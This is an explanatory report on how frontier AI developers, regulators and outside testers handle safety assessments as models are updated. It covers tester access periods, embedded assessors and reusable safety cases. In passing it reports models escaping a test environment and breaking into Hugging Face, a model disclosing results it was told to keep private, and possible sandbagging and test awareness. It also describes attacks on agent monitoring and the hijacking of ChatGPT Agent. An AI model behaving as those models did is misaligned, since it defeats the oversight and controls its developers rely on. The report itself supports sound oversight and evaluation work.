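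Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has applied since 8 July. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic explicitly does not tie these reports to releases. It promises a separate analysis in two situations:

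- It publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do. It then has 30 days to publish.

Comparing a new model with models Anthropic has already analysed guards against slow drift, as comparing with a fixed older version does in regression testing. But the policy doesn't give a number for "significantly", and the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination. Staff may have been using the model for a while by then.

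Tests of a single update can't fully cover the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if AI progress is, or seems likely to be, twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible cause. Judging the rate of progress requires a record over time, including a baseline from at least three generations of models.

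Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how grouping saves work. Its chapter on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, and covers the others in about a page. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November, and the next Risk Report could appear as late as February 2027. Until then, outsiders have to rely on the system card and any separate analysis.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the reports for improving transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

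### OpenAI's quick tests and deeper studies

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, relies on measured ability instead. It combines mostly automated "scalable evaluations", which can keep up with frequent releases, with periodic deeper studies that check whether the quick tests are right.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties. Under the framework, a model goes through quick tests before deployment, with pass marks fixed in advance. The tests measure proxies. For example, a test might ask a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, because nobody can safely test whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

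A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. After a high score, OpenAI looks for further evidence from expert red-teaming, consultations and expensive studies by outside testers. It also treats some models as having crossed a threshold only because it can't rule out that they have.

The weakness of this approach is that a quick test can wrongly clear a model. If a deeper study shows that the test has been missing a danger, the developer has to re-examine every model the test has cleared since the last deeper study. At the pace of releases in autumn 2026, that could be half a dozen models already in use.

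OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and the company's existing safeguards report doesn't address the resulting risks. Its examples include new frontier models, major changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. To spot such gains, OpenAI has to run at least some quick tests on updates it expects to be minor.

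OpenAI also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This is useful because it settles some arguments about later updates before there is pressure to release them, somewhat as regulators do when they approve change plans for medical devices in advance.

These triggers may soon change. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

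### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on updates. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can enforce these duties with fines.

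The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that signs must do a full risk assessment and give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report can follow up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report in the meantime.

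The Code also requires a developer to revise the Model Report if it has reason to think that its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training, new tools or more computing power per answer have materially changed the model. If the change was deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing it. The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that haven't changed. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment to both kinds of review.

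A developer can skip the independent outside evaluation, for which the Code otherwise suggests at least 20 business days, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must have no materially different ways of causing the harm in question, score no higher than the older model on relevant light benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and have no other known difference that would raise the risk. This exemption suits a cheaper or faster version of an existing model. An update meant to improve coding will often score too high on the benchmarks for cyber risk to qualify.

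Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most customers who adapt a model don't take on these duties, even if they remove its safeguards.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but does not prescribe any particular test. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so an update can push a model over the threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their risk assessments in the report,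 and must also publish and follow a safety framework.

That framework must explain how the developer decides which modifications are substantial. The law therefore requires the report but largely lets the company decide when one is due. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the general approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Leaving the definition to companies has some merit, because any fixed definition from 2025 might already be out of date.

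The document that legally binds a company in California may not be its best-known one. OpenAI's legal framework is the Frontier Governance Framework, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices the law doesn't require. Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements in separate documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

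New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 follow California's approach. A developer should be able to reuse much of its California framework but still has to check each state's definitions and deadlines.

At the federal level, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is voluntary and deals with cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies test models against a classified threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to any model that meets it, for up to 30 days before the model's first release to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so the Federation wants independent assessors to check the result.

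The public can't see this trigger, which is based on measured ability. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but still hadn't published it. A full 30 days would have been longer than any gap between OpenAI's main releases from Astra in September to GPT-6.2 in November.

| Rule | What triggers new work | What the developer does | Status |
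| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Publishes a Risk Report or a separate analysis | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Runs quick tests, then deeper studies if needed | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A new model, a material change, or six months for the most capable models | Assesses the risks and sends the AI Office a report | The Act binds; signing the Code is voluntary |
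| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Publishes a transparency report | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | State law; New York's applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber capability | Gives the government access for up to 30 days | Voluntary |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed compulsory risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or deploy them internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block a release. Under such a law, a company could no longer decide alone that an update needs no outside test, although someone would still have to define what counts as a new frontier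 model.

### GPT-4.1 and the choice of comparison

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. A month later OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, explained that the model added no new ways for users to interact with it and was less intelligent than o3.

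This is a reasonable argument about dangerous capabilities. If o3 has passed a thorough assessment, a weaker model probably won't help an attacker more than o3 does. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, and many customers would be replacing GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was a big improvement on that model, scoring 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified to GPT-4o's 33.2%. A rule based on relative ability could therefore require new tests for GPT-4.1 or exempt it, depending on which model the developer compares it with.

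The argument is much weaker for tendencies and safeguards, because a model can be less capable than the best model and still behave worse than the one it replaces. TechCrunch reported that SplxAI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o.

Under today's laws, the GPT-4.1 case would depend first on how much computation went into training the model, not on whether it was the best available. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI hasn't published how many GPT-4.1 took. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and outside estimates already put the original GPT-4 above it, so GPT-4.1 may well have needed a Model Report. OpenAI could have asked for lighter treatment by comparing GPT-4.1 with o3, but only after assessing o3.

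### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, a little over three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety but hadn't published a card because the release was "experimental". But within days of the launch, it had opened the model to Gemini's free users.

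Nobody disputed that a new flagship model needed testing, but people disagreed about when the deadline fell. A rule that requires a report "at release" sets no fixed date if a developer can call a version experimental while the public uses it.

SB 53 partly closes this gap. Its definition of deployment covers making a model available to others but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google could argue that it released an experimental model to get feedback, but that argument would be hard to defend for a model in a free consumer product. A Model Report on the same timetable as the card would have missed even the EU Code's extended deadline of 15 business days by a day or two.

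### An edited standing instruction

In January 2026 OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. The edit used no training compute and added no tool. It was very unlikely to give the model a dangerous new ability, so neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework would call for a full assessment. California's wording is less clear, because the model itself stays the same and the developer defines what counts as a substantial modification.

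A full assessment would be wasteful for an instruction that makes the tone friendlier. But an equally short instruction telling an agent to finish its task without stopping to ask for permission could greatly increase the number of unauthorised actions. Of the rules above, the EU Code fits this case best, because it counts a material change in a model's tendencies as a possible reason for a new assessment.

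A short edit, or one that took little computing, should therefore still get the quick tests. A prompt edit is also the easiest kind of update to test on time. The model already exists, the harness works with it, and the old results are there to compare against, so a developer can run its regression suite and its scenarios for unauthorised actions the same day. If the results barely change, the developer can release the edit without a full assessment.

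## How long do outside testers have, and would earlier access help?

A developer can test an edited prompt the same day, but outside testers have to wait until the developer gives them access. Published access periods mostly run from three working days to three weeks. Earlier access would help, mainly because designing an experiment can take longer than running it, but someone would still have to test the finished model.

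### Documented access periods

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the figures below from system cards and testers' own reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the list is a better guide to the general pattern than to any one model. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. The last column counts weekdays.

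| Model | Released | Tester | Documented period | Working days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release | 15 |
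| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

The EU Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

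Only GPT-5 comes close to the recommended 20 working days. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release on 7 August, but it delivered preliminary results on 1 August. AISI had three days to test Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the recommended time and half of what it had for Opus 4.5 ten weeks earlier. It is also less than the one to two weeks AISI allowed in 2024 for a light automated round. Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for automated research, so it was an odd model to rush, although Anthropic could argue that it wasn't substantially novel and that AISI could reuse its tests.

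Even these figures overstate the time for testing, because they count from when the developer grants access. The tester still has to connect the harness, fix whatever breaks and check that the scores make sense. The developer also needs time to act on the results. For GPT-5, it had six days between METR's preliminary results and the release.

The list covers only models with a published period, and many others had outside tests of unknown length. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Google reported that the longest continuous outside access to Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted between three and five weeks. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok-4. Neither company named its testers, so outsiders can't easily confirm these figures. Testers also have a reason to mention a short period, since it limits what they can conclude, so the published periods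 may be shorter than is typical.

The list ends in April 2026. In July, some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. METR has continued to test models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But many smaller updates probably never reach an outside tester. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best available.

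### Caps, checkpoints and missing information

Axios reported that testers often share a single connection to the model, with a limit on how much they can use it. That limit can matter more than the number of days they have. AISI's larger budget for a cyber task is 50 million tokens per attempt, so a tester with 100 such tasks and five attempts at each needs up to 25 billion tokens. If the developer allows 2 million tokens a minute, using that many takes almost nine days of continuous running. If three testers share the limit equally, each needs 26 days to run the same tests, and a tester with eight days of access finishes less than a third of them.

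A developer could fix this without moving the release date. Google told the Future of Life Institute that its testers get higher limits than customers do. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it sets no limits for testers.

The model may also change during the test. SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in its eight days, and METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. If a new checkpoint arrives halfway through, the tester can either finish testing the old one, which won't be released, or start again with half the time left.

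Many testers have only black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the answers but can't look inside the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this limits how confident a tester can be in the results. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, that it refused, or that it held back. Access to the model's written reasoning helps the tester tell these apart.

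METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. The guide probably saved METR some elicitation work.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. Testers can't easily refuse such conditions when companies grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access. Even a tester that is free to criticise the company may hesitate to do so if it wants access to the next model.

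### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. That left Apollo at most eight working days to test the second checkpoint before release, and Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter.

Apollo decided it needed further experiments and expected them to take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment of the model, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. The release went ahead without one, though AISI and the US government's testing centre had each tested the model.

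Apollo could easily have run the existing tests and reported that they had found nothing alarming. Readers of the system card might have taken that as reassurance, even though Apollo didn't think it had enough evidence. Because Apollo declined, readers could at least see that evidence was missing.

Apollo still had to design its experiments, so more computing power or a higher usage limit wouldn't have solved its problem. If it had seen a similar checkpoint a month earlier, it might have had the experiments ready by the time the final model arrived.

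### Government testers

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The latest name change followed an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

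Government testers can use national-security information in their tests, which AISI says gives state bodies an advantage over private ones. They can also be good at finding security holes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the CAISI team understand how the system fitted together, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new security holes and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it combined them with a way to hijack the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The attack let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

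In a shorter test, the team might have marked both holes as harmless. Early access made the work easier here, but the team also needed time with the finished product.

The UK institute's access became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it on 1 September, the first time it had left the institute out of such tests. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The report, relayed in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article.

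GPT-6 Astra had come out a few weeks earlier, and AISI had tested it before release, so the policy was either new or had exceptions. METR published its pre-release test of Opus 5.5 on the day the model came out. If Politico's account is right, METR, a private US nonprofit, could test that model before release while an allied government couldn't.

By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced this and said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

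Giving each tester access in turn takes time. Executive Order 14409 already allows the US government up to 30 days with some models. If AISI can start only after the US government finishes, the developer has to delay the release or give AISI less time.

### The case for testing during development

Starting the outside test a few weeks sooner would help with the deadlines, but some testers want to start much earlier, while the model is still in training. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued for this in January 2025. A powerful AI model is already a hazard inside the company, where an employee could misuse it or someone could steal it, and taking the model off the market does nothing about a stolen copy. Testing just before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the customer.

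At a minimum, METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked for better forecasts of what a model would be able to do, stronger security and more public disclosure. It wanted to keep pre-release tests as well, because they can still prevent a lot of misuse by outsiders.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, went further in July 2026. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, because a smart misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal tests. Two OpenAI disclosures that month are good evidence for his view. The company disclosed that a model had posted benchmark results publicly after being told to keep them private, and a day later that other models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried.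 OpenAI’s escaping models show why* pointed out that the public had access to none of these versions.

Access four weeks before GPT-5's release was still too late by METR's standard. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the outside safety tests finished after it had broadly deployed the model internally. xAI said that its outside tests of Grok-4 finished before broad internal deployment.

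Testers who get access during training can also see evidence that a finished model doesn't provide. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives an example in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. A model that lets people shut it down may have no objection to being shut down, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that particular test. The training data can show which is true. This evidence is especially useful if the test is less reliable because the model can tell it's being tested.

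These arguments support early testing in general more strongly than early testing by outsiders, because a developer's own team already has the checkpoints and data. But that team may share its employer's blind spots, as when OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders might have made the same mistake, though they would have had less reason to trust the company's assumptions.

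### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

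Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is still developing a middle tier, which would let evaluators publish without approval but give them less access than METR has.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come mainly from Zvi, who quotes the announcements at length, and from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

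| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
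| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

Under one such compromise, Apollo can examine OpenAI's training data and send queries to intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or trade secrets, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If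 OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Zvi welcomed the agreements and liked all four choices, but concluded that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study covers less than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, described outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

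Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for having the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the criticism.

Anthropic's arrangement has drawn milder criticism, mostly about the small size of METR's team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compared the team with the resident examiners at large banks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Reuters had also reported that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

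Small teams can still find real problems. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found more vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI that ended in August 2026. Both exercises tested systems that stay in place from one model to the next, so they didn't have to fit into the last week before a release.

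An evaluator inside the company can still be late. METR reviewed two chapters of Anthropic's August Risk Report, publishing one review on 20 October and the other on 5 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later.

### What earlier access costs

Each outside tester adds another way for secrets to leak. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who can study a model's safety filters may learn how to get around them. Some kinds of access also let a tester work out details of the model's design. Two incidents make these worries plausible. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI (2026) reported the same month that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners.

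Companies can reduce the danger by keeping the work on their own premises. In the OpenAI exercise, staff accompanied the two researchers, whose computers never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could also redact the public summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Escorting the researchers and keeping their computers on site is somewhat inconvenient but protects secrets, whereas the redaction terms make it harder for the public to judge the result. Anthropic's agreement with METR is better on this point.

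A shortage of staff may be the harder limit. Someone at the developer has to arrange access, answer questions and supervise visitors, often while colleagues are preparing a release. The testers are short of people too. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

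Giving everyone 20 working days would increase testers' workload. If testing had started four weeks before each of OpenAI's five main releases between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, it would have run without a break from 6 August to 17 November. In early September, testers would have had three releases to test at once from this developer alone. They could keep up only by checking some updates much more lightly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information may be enough for a minor update, while larger jumps in ability call for more.

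Working closely with a company can also make a tester less independent. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free access and tokens from developers. Google pays its outside testers for their time. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. These ties don't prove that a report will be biased, but readers should know about them.

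*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose such ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms seem especially useful because they would stop a developer from seeking out the most agreeable auditor and save the weeks now spent negotiating each agreement.

Even with standard terms, results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model, so earlier access is most useful for preparation. Suppose a full outside assessment takes 20 working days, with 12 for designing and debugging the experiments and 8 for running them and checking the results. A tester who gets a similar checkpoint 12 working days early can use it to design and debug the experiments, and then needs 8 days with the final model. That is still more than the 6 days AISI had with Opus 4.5 or the 3 it had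 with Opus 4.6.

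## Can a safety case be carried over from one version to the next?

A safety case is a written argument, based on test results, that a model is safe enough to use. After an update, parts of the argument may still be sound, and a developer that knows which parts has less to redo.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace safety cases to safety-critical industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developers of the most advanced models, who should be able to explain why a system poses no unacceptable risk.

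*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot do X". Evidence is test results and other facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. It is easy to leave out, but a low score on a hacking exam is evidence about real attacks only if the exam resembles them. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

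In the older industries, engineers design a system to a precise specification and work out how each part could fail. The same input produces the same output, so once they have validated the system, the safety case changes little until the next redesign or certification. Aircraft software, for example, stays frozen after certification.

AI models don't fit this pattern. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues also point out that further training, new data or new tools can invalidate the old evidence.

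### An invented case and its first update

Suppose a developer claims that version 1 of its model "cannot give serious help with a cyberattack". It reasons that an attacker has to break into a computer and then move through the network to something valuable, so a model that is poor at both can't help much. It has three test results:

- Human baseline: beginners solved an average of 4 out of 50 tasks that require writing an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break in. Professionals solved 31. The developer therefore set a limit of 10 for the model. This work took six weeks.
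- Exploit test: version 1 solved 3 of the same 50 tasks. This took a day.
- Network test: in 20 attempts at a simulated attack with 12 steps, version 1 never got past step 4. The developer had set the limit at step 8. This took two weeks.

The developer then trains the model further in coding and releases it as version 2. The developer also lets customers use up to 50 million tokens on a task, instead of 10 million.

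| Part of the case | After the update | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human baseline | Still holds | No model took part, and the tasks are the same |
| Exploit test | Must be rerun; version 2 solves 17 of 50 | The new training was in coding |
| Network test | Must be rerun; version 2 reaches step 6 | The model has changed and can work for longer |
| "The model is poor at breaking in" | Fails | 17 is above the limit of 10 |
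| "The model is poor at moving through a network" | Holds, with less margin | Step 6 is below the limit of step 8 |
| "The model cannot give serious help" | Fails | The argument needed both of the smaller claims |

Redoing everything would have taken more than eight weeks, about twice the longest gap between OpenAI's main releases from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2. Keeping the human baseline cuts this to about two weeks. If the developer runs the exploit test first, it learns after one day that the main claim has failed.

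The developer then needs a different argument, perhaps that the model can help an attacker but that filters and monitoring stop users from getting that help. None of the three results is evidence that the filters work, so the developer has to test the finished filters by attacking them, which it can't do until late in the process. It would have been better off drafting this second argument while the first one still held.

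### Limits, triggers and comparisons

A developer can write the safety case so that it is easier to see when it stops applying. Lee and colleagues recommend conditional claims, which state the context, controls and abilities that the developer has assumed. In the example, the developer could have claimed that version 1 cannot give serious help "with the tools used in testing and at most 10 million tokens per task". If the developer had then raised the token limit, the claim would no longer have covered the model, even without new training. This condition is probably worth writing down, because AISI found that a larger budget increased the time horizon on cyber tasks sevenfold.

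The limit can also be a date. Suppose a model manages 2-hour tasks and the danger level is 8 hours. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, which was AISI's earlier estimate for cyber tasks, a successor would reach the danger level after two doublings, or about nine months. If renewing the safety case takes three months, the work has to start by the sixth month.

The developer can also list triggers, which are events that reopen the case before its date, such as a new tool or a jump in a benchmark score. Anthropic's Risk Reports add a fixed schedule. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work by Cârlan and others on "dynamic safety cases", which link claims to live measurements. In the example, the developer could reopen the case if its monitoring showed customers using version 1 to write working exploits, but this helps only with behaviour that the monitoring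 can detect.

For a small update, the developer may only need to claim that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. To check this, the developer only has to run both versions on the same tests. But the claim is only as strong as the safety case for the old version. Lee and colleagues note that people often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified.

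The developer should still keep the original limit of 10, because several small increases could each pass the comparison and together exceed it.

### Evidence marked in advance for renewal

Some of the sorting in the example could happen before the update exists. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose attaching labels to the claims in a safety case so that software can help to maintain it:

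1. While writing the case, engineers label the claims whose evidence will come later or need renewal. They also estimate what it would cost to renew the evidence.
2. While the system is in use, monitors check the assumptions behind the claims. Some claims have a confidence score, and the software reopens a claim if its score falls below a set level, such as 0.95.
3. After a change, engineers gather the modifications, logs and incident reports. They use the labels to sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
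4. They decide which invalid and uncertain claims to deal with first, based on cost and importance for safety, and whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. Each renewed claim gets a new version number.

The "uncertain" category is useful for language models. If version 2 had solved 8 of the 50 exploit tasks, it would have been under the limit of 10, or 20%. But with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 8% to 29%, so the true rate could be above the limit. The developer should run more tasks before calling the claim valid.

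The researchers illustrate their method with a robot that patrols a nuclear storage site, slowing down when radiation passes one threshold and stopping when it passes a higher one. They built only the part for the design stage, and the stages for monitoring and later updates are a proposal. Their software rewrites the argument automatically when results from one of their two verification tools change, but engineers still have to link results from the other by hand.

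The robot is also much easier to reason about than a language model. Its controller has so few states that a computer can check every one in a mathematical model, and nobody can do that for GPT-6 Astra. An AI developer could still copy the record-keeping, because that requires no proofs.

Deciding what is still valid would be harder. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that, in existing practice, people tend to overestimate how much of a safety case a change affects, so they redo work unnecessarily. With language models, underestimating the effect seems the bigger danger. The updates that Sheng and Lu studied made some correct answers wrong even though average scores rose, so a developer can't assume that training in coding has left a model's honesty or knowledge of biology unchanged. Results can carry over without a check if no model took part in producing them. The developer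 needs at least a quick test for everything else.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

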